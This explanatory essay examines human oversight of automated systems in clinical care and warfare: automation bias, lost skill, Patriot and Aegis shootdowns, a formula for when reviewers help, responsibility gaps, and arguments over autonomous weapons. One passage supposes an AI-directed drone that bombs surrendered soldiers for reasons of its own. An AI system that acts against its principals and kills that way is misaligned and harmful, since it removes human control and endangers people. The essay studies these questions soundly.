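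Reviewers in care can usually get independent information more easily than reviewers in combat. A clinician can examine or telephone the patient and so get information that the software never had, while a targeting officer would need another sensor or a source on the ground. But the clinician loses this advantage if the job consists of reading a file that the software has already summarised, with its recommendation at the top.

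### Loss of skill

A reviewer can lose the ability to judge cases by leaving them to a machine. The best-known clinical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

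The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. It is also unclear from the lower detection rate whether the doctors had lost a skill or had stopped searching as hard because they were used to the AI's help. Either would be bad for the patient, but doctors can recover concentration more quickly than skill.

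Some laboratory evidence suggests that a machine can keep affecting people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of three experiments from 2023, people sorted images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same errors after the experimenters took the AI away, and extended them to ambiguous images. They seem to have learned a wrong rule from the AI rather than forgotten an old skill, and the same might happen to a trainee who has never worked without a machine.

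Aviation faced this problem earlier. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics later argued that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying by hand. Kahn and colleagues also blame the flurry of cockpit warnings, which made it very hard for the crew to recognise what was happening, so the crash is not clear evidence of lost skill.

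In the armed forces, an operator may never acquire the skill. Hawley reports that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army put less experienced people in its crews and trained them less. He thinks the Army should have done the opposite, since correcting a complicated machine takes more knowledge than operating a simple one. Routine transfers also moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert in this one.

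### The Patriot shootdowns and the Aegis system

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is crowded and identification is harder, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. The following year, Hawley warned in an unpublished paper that the Army was trusting the system too much.

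During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders responded by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before the system fired.

This precaution did not prevent the next shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only for them to prepare, but the units under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

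An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and their commanders encouraged them to trust the system without question. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence was also worried that crews were not absorbing what their displays showed. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which met the formal requirement for human approval, but the crew still fired at the wrong target.

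The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as Patriot, including firing by itself, but the Navy organised its use differently. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

The Navy distrusted the machine but still made mistakes. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two systems, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

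In the West Point article, Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. But the crew may have misread the display under stress, as there is little sign that they considered the correct information and rejected it. More trust in Aegis would have helped if they had disbelieved it, but if they misread it, they needed a clearer display or a calmer person to check.

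Three accidents are too few to show whether the Army's approach was more dangerous than the Navy's, and the services faced different threats. After 2003, the Army added oversight to decisions to fire and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script.

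### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

The Patriot crews accepted the machine's errors, while the *Vincennes* crew acted against correct information. A reviewer's value depends on how often each happens. If a decision has only two options, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, then:

P(wrong action) = P(machine wrong) × P(person accepts the error) + P(machine right) × P(person wrongly overrides)

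P stands for probability. Without a reviewer, the probability of a wrong action is the probability that the machine is wrong. The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions, using invented numbers.

| Invented case | Machine wrong | Reviewer accepts errors | Reviewer wrongly overrides | Wrong actions without reviewer | Wrong actions with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, mediocre machine | 10% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 60 + 18 = 78 |
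| Rushed reviewer, mediocre machine | 10% | 90% | 2% | 100 | 90 + 18 = 108 |
| Careful reviewer, good machine | 2% | 60% | 2% | 20 | 12 + 20 = 32 |

In the top row, the reviewer catches 40 of the machine's 100 errors and spoils 18 of its 900 correct outputs, so the review is worthwhile. When the same person is rushed and catches only 10 errors, the review does more harm than good. With the better machine, even the careful reviewer increases the number of wrong actions, because there are few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. The careful reviewer breaks even when the machine is wrong in just under 5 per cent of cases.

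A better machine may also make its reviewer less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people accepted more errors from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. A hospital that replaces its software with a more accurate version should therefore not assume its doctors will keep catching the same share of errors.

Counting wrong actions treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the reviewer checks only recommendations to attack. With the good machine, the reviewer prevents 8 unlawful strikes and wrongly stops about 20 lawful ones. Most people would consider that an acceptable trade-off, although a commander whose troops are under fire might hesitate. Similarly, a physician who reviews only refusals of care might restore 8 patients' treatment and approve 20 unnecessary treatments. The review is worthwhile if catching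 an error prevents, on average, more than about two and a half times the harm caused by overriding a correct output. People have to decide how to weigh these harms, because error rates don't measure how bad each error is.

The real probabilities are hard to find because counts of disagreements and successful appeals leave out the errors that nobody noticed. An organisation could insert cases with known answers among the real ones and count how many errors its reviewers catch. It would have to do this under the usual workload, since reviewers would perform differently in a quiet room.

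Average results can hide serious failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in health care and other settings where AI help made people perform either slightly better or much worse. The experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them. An organisation therefore needs to know how its staff perform when the machine is badly wrong, even if that happens rarely.

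### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people cannot perform most of the tasks these policies give them. He also argued that oversight rules make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because a person is supposed to catch the errors, and easier to blame that person when something goes wrong.

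Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. An agency that cannot make this case should not use the algorithm for that decision. Green does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

Experience with the Patriot missile system supports the political point. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term and the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used them. Officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body at the system's control station".

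The experiments only partly support Green's claim about human ability. Radiologists and Holbrook's volunteers often followed bad advice, but the West Point cadets mostly did not, and the most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false marks. This suggests that review can work when capable people have a way to check the answer. It also makes Green's demand for evidence more reasonable, because an agency with good reviewers should be able to prove it.

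### Evidence for remedies

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants all did this, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The precaution is therefore not enough, but the experiment can't show whether it helps, because nobody saw the robot's advice first. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing the advice only on request. Recording a first judgement also lets an auditor see who changed their mind and check whether they were right to do so.

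The evidence for training is more direct, although the West Point comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. The content of training seems to matter more than the hours. Patriot crews drilled often, but the drills taught them to carry out a procedure quickly. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases in which the machine is sometimes wrong, so that crews learn when to trust it. Clinicians could train the same way, and some of their cases should come without AI advice, to maintain the skill that the endoscopists may have lost.

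None of the experiments above compared a heavy workload with a light one, so the case for workload limits rests mostly on calculations of the time available for each review and on what psychologists know about vigilance. An organisation could set its own limit by inserting known errors and reducing the number of cases per shift until reviewers caught an acceptable share of them. This would slow decisions down, which has its own drawbacks in a military campaign or a crowded hospital. But an agency that refuses to accept those drawbacks should not claim that its reviewers are in control.

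A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 60 per cent of the mediocre machine's errors, independently of the other, and either can override it. Only 36 of the 100 errors then get past both, instead of 60. But together they also wrongly override about 36 correct outputs, twice as many as one reviewer would, so the total number of wrong decisions falls only from 78 to 72. A second reviewer is therefore useful mainly where accepting an error is much worse than wrongly overriding the machine, as when the decision is whether to strike a house or end someone's nursing care.

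The gain from a second review also depends on its independence from the first. A colleague who works from the same screen, or who knows that somebody has already approved the case, is likely to miss the same errors. The officer who did the second review in Iraq was responding to the same false track as the launch crews.

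## Who answers for a machine's decision

Hawley and the Army board disagreed about who was to blame for the second Patriot shootdown, but both assumed that someone was to blame. Some philosophers argue that certain machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how responsibility is divided for ordinary products. The manufacturer specifies how a product behaves in normal use, and the instructions give the user enough control to answer for the results. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th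 floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be costly. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Together, the two articles support the following argument:

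1. A person is fairly responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee the harm.
2. Programmers cannot control or predict everything that a machine does once it learns from experience.
3. The person who puts the machine to work, such as a commander, may not be able to do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harms that such machines cause.

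Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires, at a minimum, that someone can answer for the decision to kill him, and that his family is entitled to know who decided and why. On this view, it would be wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody was responsible for the deaths it caused.

On the fourth premise, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it or destroying it. He concludes that these would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. But a robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

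Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that act on their own values and goals, and there is no sign that the systems used in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran do that. He accepts that weapons with limited autonomy, which steer themselves towards a target, raise the same ethical questions as other long-range weapons. Matthias's version covers more machines because it requires only that nobody can fully predict what the machine will do. A neural network, for example, stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, so people can find out how it behaves only by testing it.

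### Accepting a known risk

Armed forces generally hold that a commander accepts the risk when she deploys an autonomous weapon, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is still responsible when shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon as an unreliable dumb one, although its makers promote it as more accurate. He thinks that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it eventually becomes unfair to blame the commander for its choices.

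*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, defends the military reply with a different comparison. A man who knows that he has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, a commander does not know which mistake an autonomous weapon will make, but she knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians.

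The disagreement is about what a person has to foresee to be responsible. Matthias anticipates the reply in a footnote, saying that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly, does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But people, like the driver, often answer for risks without knowing exactly how things will go wrong. The reply is convincing when the possible harms are of a familiar kind. The Cambridge chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

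The driver could also have stayed at home, whereas a soldier under orders has less choice about which weapon to use, and a nurse usually has no say in which software the hospital buys. In such cases, the official who approved the purchase may be the one who accepted the risk. Taking a risk is a lesser wrong than intending the harm, so a commander who accepts a small chance of hitting civilians is not guilty of what Sparrow's aircraft did.

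Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They point out that when the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa kill people, there is no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible, along with the adults who helped to arm and lead them. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at least negligent, and the same applies to giving one to a machine.

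### Dividing responsibility in advance

Several people may each be responsible for part of an outcome. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem, because a hierarchy already distributes responsibility among its members. In Simpson and Müller's account, regulators would set a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a weapon must achieve in attacking only legitimate targets. Engineers would have to build the weapon to that level, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions for which it was approved.

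Responsibility for a machine's decision has been compared to responsibility for a bridge collapse. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too.

Devitt's advance control directive would record such duties before a mission, as a kind of contract that investigators could examine afterwards. This is useful, but a document cannot give anyone the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

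Another reply is that responsibility is no harder to assign for machines than for complex organisations. The Cambridge chapter discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had provided no warning lights for the captain. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out each one's share. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody to hold responsible.

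The known facts of the Minab strike suggest a problem of many hands. An analyst logged the changes at the site in an unconnected system, other people left the main record out of date, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings. An investigation with full access could probably establish who failed in which duty. But if the Pentagon never publishes the results, it may make no difference to bereaved families that responsibility could be traced.

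### Whether a gap may be acceptable

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons could cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody has done wrong, because building every bridge to withstand such floods would waste resources. Similarly, a weapon might attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants even though regulators, engineers and commanders had all done their duty.

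One objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept the risk, while civilians in an enemy country do neither. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to move a risk from one group to another. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
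| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E but seems unfair, because it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, since the attacker's soldiers would avoid the risk of combat and civilians on the other side would be safer than if human soldiers fought. They require that the risk to those civilians be lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

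These conditions are stricter than they look. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in each strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half and the weapon would fail the first condition. Nobody has good figures for this comparison, and Simpson and Müller leave open whether the risk would be lower.

The Cambridge chapter argues that a responsibility gap would not always be a moral disaster. People hold each other responsible partly to prevent further harm and partly to show respect for victims. A programmer can sometimes prevent the same harm from happening again by correcting the software, and a funeral can honour the dead without anyone being punished. But Sparrow thinks the family is owed an explanation of why the attack happened, and a funeral doesn't provide one. Correcting the software also depends on someone having a duty to find the fault.

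### Blame, guilt and compensation

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap seem larger than it is. Responsibility comes in at least four kinds, which have different requirements.

| Kind | Who answers | What it requires | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person, sometimes a group | Knowledge, control and a free choice | Criticism, or a duty to apologise |
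| Criminal guilt | Usually a person | A defined crime, normally with intent or knowledge | Punishment |
| State responsibility | A state | A breach of international law by people acting for the state | Reparation, and an end to the breach |
| Civil liability | A person, employer or manufacturer | Negligence or, under strict liability, harm from something such as a defective product | Compensation |

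**Command responsibility** is a rule of criminal law about failing to control subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that forces under their effective control commit. This applies if they knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. (Devitt uses the term more broadly, to cover the moral and legal responsibility of people in command.)

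The rule that commanders must prevent their subordinates' crimes does not fit machines well, because a weapon has no criminal intent and so commits no crime. The rule would still apply if a subordinate deliberately launched the weapon at civilians. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to charge the commander over her own decision to use it. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, so it would not cover a commander who misjudged a weapon. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which might cover a commander who knew that a weapon often misidentified buses as military lorries and used it in a town anyway. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to the Rome Statute.

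State responsibility avoids part of this difficulty. A state that is party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, so a victim does not have to identify the officer at fault. The United Nations mission on Minab similarly made its finding against the United States as a whole. But the state must have broken a rule. Even when an attack kills civilians, there may be no breach if the state's forces took all feasible precautions and met the law's other requirements.

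Civil liability can require much less control than criminal guilt. Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Victims can therefore receive compensation when nobody deserves blame. They seldom receive it in war, and American law excludes negligence claims against the government arising from wartime combat.

Patients have better prospects of holding someone liable. **Clinical liability** usually means liability for negligence, which arises when a clinician falls below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and harms a patient as a result. The employer often has to pay for an employee's negligence, and may also be negligent itself, for example by buying software it never tested.

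Claims against manufacturers are about to become easier in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim for a defective program without proving negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Matthias gave this ability as a reason why the manufacturer could not fairly be held liable.

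### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had little control, which is the opposite problem to a responsibility gap. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a reading that misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. The operators made mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them.

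The rules for certifying technology can have a similar effect. Under the rules Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, as on Air France Flight 447, officially only the pilot can have failed. Airbus had already begun replacing the type of speed sensor that iced up on that flight, but the aircraft still had the old ones.

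In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. Investigators later found that the software had not correctly identified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch the road, so she was not necessarily a scapegoat, but her mistake does not explain why the car did not brake.

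Operators are not always blamed for accidents with complex machines. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and partly because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported it. Her evidence is mostly about public perceptions in the United States and does not establish how often courts misplace blame.

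### A commander and an unforeseen target

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to spend six hours searching a valley for mobile rocket launchers. In the fifth hour, it dives on a lorry carrying a drilling rig and kills the well-diggers inside. Before launch, the commander could choose the area, duration and type of target, read the weapon's test results, and ask whether civilians were working in the valley. She could intervene after launch only if the weapon had a working radio link.

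If she knew that the weapon confused rigs with launchers and that an aid agency was drilling in the valley, she is to blame, and she might be criminally guilty where the law requires only recklessness. If the procurement office withheld the test results, it bears most of the blame, unless she should have noticed that they were missing. In either case, her state would probably be responsible for failing to take precautions.

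The case is hardest when nobody could have expected the confusion and the well-diggers arrived after launch. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) use a similar example of civilians entering the area a loitering munition is patrolling. They conclude that someone must be able to intervene during the mission, partly to prevent such accidents.

The commander cannot excuse herself merely by saying that she did not expect a drilling rig. She knew that people move around over six hours, and she chose a long search without a radio link. A one-hour search would have ended before the well-diggers came. If six hours was a reasonable choice, given what she knew and the danger from the rockets, the well-diggers' deaths may be nobody's fault. In that case, the state could still compensate the families, and it should restrict the weapon's use.

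### A nurse and a faulty alert

A hospital patient with diabetes wears a glucose sensor, and a software update makes it read too high. His blood sugar is normal, but his nurse gets an alert that it is dangerously high and gives him the insulin dose prescribed for that reading. The insulin lowers his blood sugar so far that he has a seizure.

The nurse could not have known about the update, but she could have noticed that the patient had eaten little and looked well. A finger-prick test would have taken about two minutes, and most competent nurses would probably have done one before giving insulin if this had been the only alert. But she had 90 alerts in a 12-hour shift, and doing a test for each would have taken three hours. A fair judgement of negligence has to consider those conditions, and the hospital may be liable for creating them. The manufacturer may be liable for the defective update.

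If she does the test, sees a normal result and withholds the insulin, she has overridden the alert correctly. A hospital that counts every override as a failure to follow procedure would record her good decision as a mistake, and she might hesitate to make it again.

Suppose that after weeks of false alerts, a nurse dismisses a true one without testing the patient, who becomes seriously ill. She is partly responsible, because she could have checked. But the managers who knew about the false alerts and left the system running had more power to prevent the harm. The alert log may contain only her name, so investigators should also find out how often the alert was wrong, who approved the system update and how many patients she had that night.

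## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon choose whom to kill even if investigators could trace every death it caused to a responsible person. Others think that refusing such weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. The two sides often argue about different questions, because only some of the objections depend on how well the weapon works.

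In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins test objections to autonomous weapons by imagining one that wins a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the attacker's own forces. An objection that still applies to this weapon is an objection in principle. The objection that autonomous weapons mistake farmers for fighters does not apply to it, so better technology could in theory resolve it.

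Some objections are hard to classify as technical or moral. Skerker and colleagues treat telling soldiers from civilians as a technical problem that engineers might one day solve and that commanders can avoid by limiting where a weapon operates. Enemark disagrees in his written evidence to the UK Parliament, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. He argues that a camera can detect an object with the size and shape of a rifle, but a moral judgement also has to consider who is carrying it and why. He adds that no calculation can settle proportionality, because a human life and a military objective have no common unit. Human commanders have no common unit either, so this objection counts against machines only if human judgement is the right way to decide without one.

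According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Noel Sharkey warned that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and speed up fighting beyond human control. Making these weapons more accurate does not remove either danger, and it may tempt governments to fight more often.

### The humanitarian case

The best-known defender of autonomous weapons is Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army partly funded. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in war, though he did not claim they would behave perfectly. The table lists his six reasons and adds a comparison with a weapon that has the same sensors but a human operator at a safe distance.

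| Advantage Arkin expects from a robot | Would a remotely operated weapon share it? |
|---|---|
| It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Yes, because the operator is out of danger |
| Its sensors may see more than a person can, for example through walls | Yes |
| It feels no fear or anger | Partly, since the operator need not fear for their own life but may still be angry |
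| It need not force new information to fit what it already believes, as the *Vincennes* crew may have done | Not reliably |
| It combines information from many sources very fast | Partly, because software can do this before a person decides |
| It can record and report crimes by the soldiers it works with | Yes |

Arkin relied on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq for evidence of how human troops behave. About 10 per cent said they had hit or kicked noncombatants or needlessly damaged their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say they had mistreated noncombatants as those with low levels.

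Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that if robots obeyed the laws of war better than people, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons.

Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, and not soon. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards but considered a ban premature. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) describes opponents of regulation who go further than Arkin and say that any prohibition would be morally counterproductive.

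Defenders also argue that autonomous weapons protect the soldiers who would otherwise fight. Armed forces have a duty to protect their own people, but the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) points out that remotely operated weapons protect them too. The argument therefore favours autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones only where a person would react too slowly, as in defence against incoming missiles.

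### What evidence would support it

The Iraq survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it offers little evidence of what robots would do instead. Much of the mistreatment it recorded was blows and property damage during patrols and searches, work that a weapon that only finds and strikes targets would not take over. Misidentification is more relevant. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite a finding that it accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Better sensors might have prevented some of those casualties, but they would not have corrected an out-of-date record like the one at Minab.

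To test the claim that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians, researchers would have to compare them with human-operated weapons on similar missions and have independent investigators establish who was hit. If human-operated weapons wrongly struck civilians in 5 per cent of attacks and autonomous weapons did so in 2.5 per cent, researchers would need about 900 attacks of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know whether commanders attacked more often once they had autonomous weapons.

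Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The ICRC noted in 2018 that claims of lower risk to civilians lacked supporting evidence, and the wartime figures from Ukraine measure how often drones hit their targets, not how many civilians they spared.

An autonomous weapon should often be compared with a remote operator rather than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, because most of the advantages in the table come from better sensors or from keeping people out of danger. Arkin could reply that remote operators also make serious mistakes, and he cites reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. But those mistakes are a reason to include remote operators in the comparison. Enemark separately objects that defenders measure machines against human frailty rather than against what better-trained people could achieve. By that standard, a worse machine would pass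 if soldiers' conduct got worse.

People are also good at showing mercy, which a count of war crimes would not record. Arkin quotes a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, and Arkin presents it as a failure to create effective fighters. But a soldier who lets a lawful target live has shown mercy, and Enemark considers the loss of such opportunities a moral drawback of replacing soldiers with machines.

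### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. In his view a killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged it legitimate in that particular case. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, based a similar conclusion on human dignity. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human being is not a mere object, so nobody may take a life without considering whether this person's death is justified.
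2. A machine can match a person to a description, but it cannot consider the value of a life or look for another way out.
3. When a machine selects the target, nobody has considered that person's death.
4. The killing therefore treats the person as an object, even if the target was lawful and a soldier would have fired too.

Heyns said the targets of such weapons become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes". He also thought it mattered that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even if the appeal would have failed.

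One objection is that ordinary weapons do not respect dignity either. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, among others, doubts that autonomous weapons are special in this respect. Someone under an artillery barrage cannot plead with the gunners, who probably do not know that he exists. Renic and Schwarz accept that an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone may carry the same explosives and do the same damage to a body. They answer that the wrong lies in letting a system choose the target when it cannot weigh a person's moral worth.

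The process does differ, because a person chooses the particular target of a cruise missile but not that of an autonomous weapon. But choosing a location is not the same as considering the people in it. The planners of the Minab strike selected a particular building and, as far as anyone knows, gave no thought to the children inside. Much of modern warfare violates dignity if dignity requires someone to consider each person, but requiring only that a human choose the target sets a standard that is too easy to meet.

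Skerker and colleagues try to base the objection more firmly on what soldiers owe each other. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack, but only to others who can reason morally and understand the value of a human life. A robot has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so it cannot understand this value or hold the permission. A commander who sends one to kill therefore breaks what they call the "martial contract".

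This explains why a bomb might be acceptable when a robot is not, since a human uses the permission when aiming the bomb. But the account assumes that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to kill, even if one side is fighting an unjust war, and many philosophers reject that. It fits volunteers better than conscripts, whose case Skerker and colleagues set aside. It also barely applies to civilians, who never agreed to be attacked.

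Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, reviewed the dignity argument in 2019. She opposes autonomous weapons and accepts that they can violate dignity in several senses of the word. But she concluded that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that the word is too ambiguous to be the only basis for opposing autonomous weapons. She advised critics to also rely on the weapons' difficulty in complying with the law, the need for human judgement, and the risk to international stability. This seems right, because a government that rejects the dignity argument may still worry about a weapon that cannot recognise surrender.

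### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections of their own. One is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot have it. Systems that learn from examples weaken this objection, because nobody gives them a list of rules, although that does not show that they have moral judgement. The other objection would apply even if a machine always gave the right answer:

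1. Someone who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons, for example to stop an attack, and not out of hatred.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard something as a reason.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
4. A machine therefore never kills for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person.

To support the first step, they imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He attacks only lawful targets, yet most people would find something wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who, like the machine, feels no moral concern for anyone. A few such people may slip through recruitment, but a state that deliberately filled its army with them would be doing something worse.

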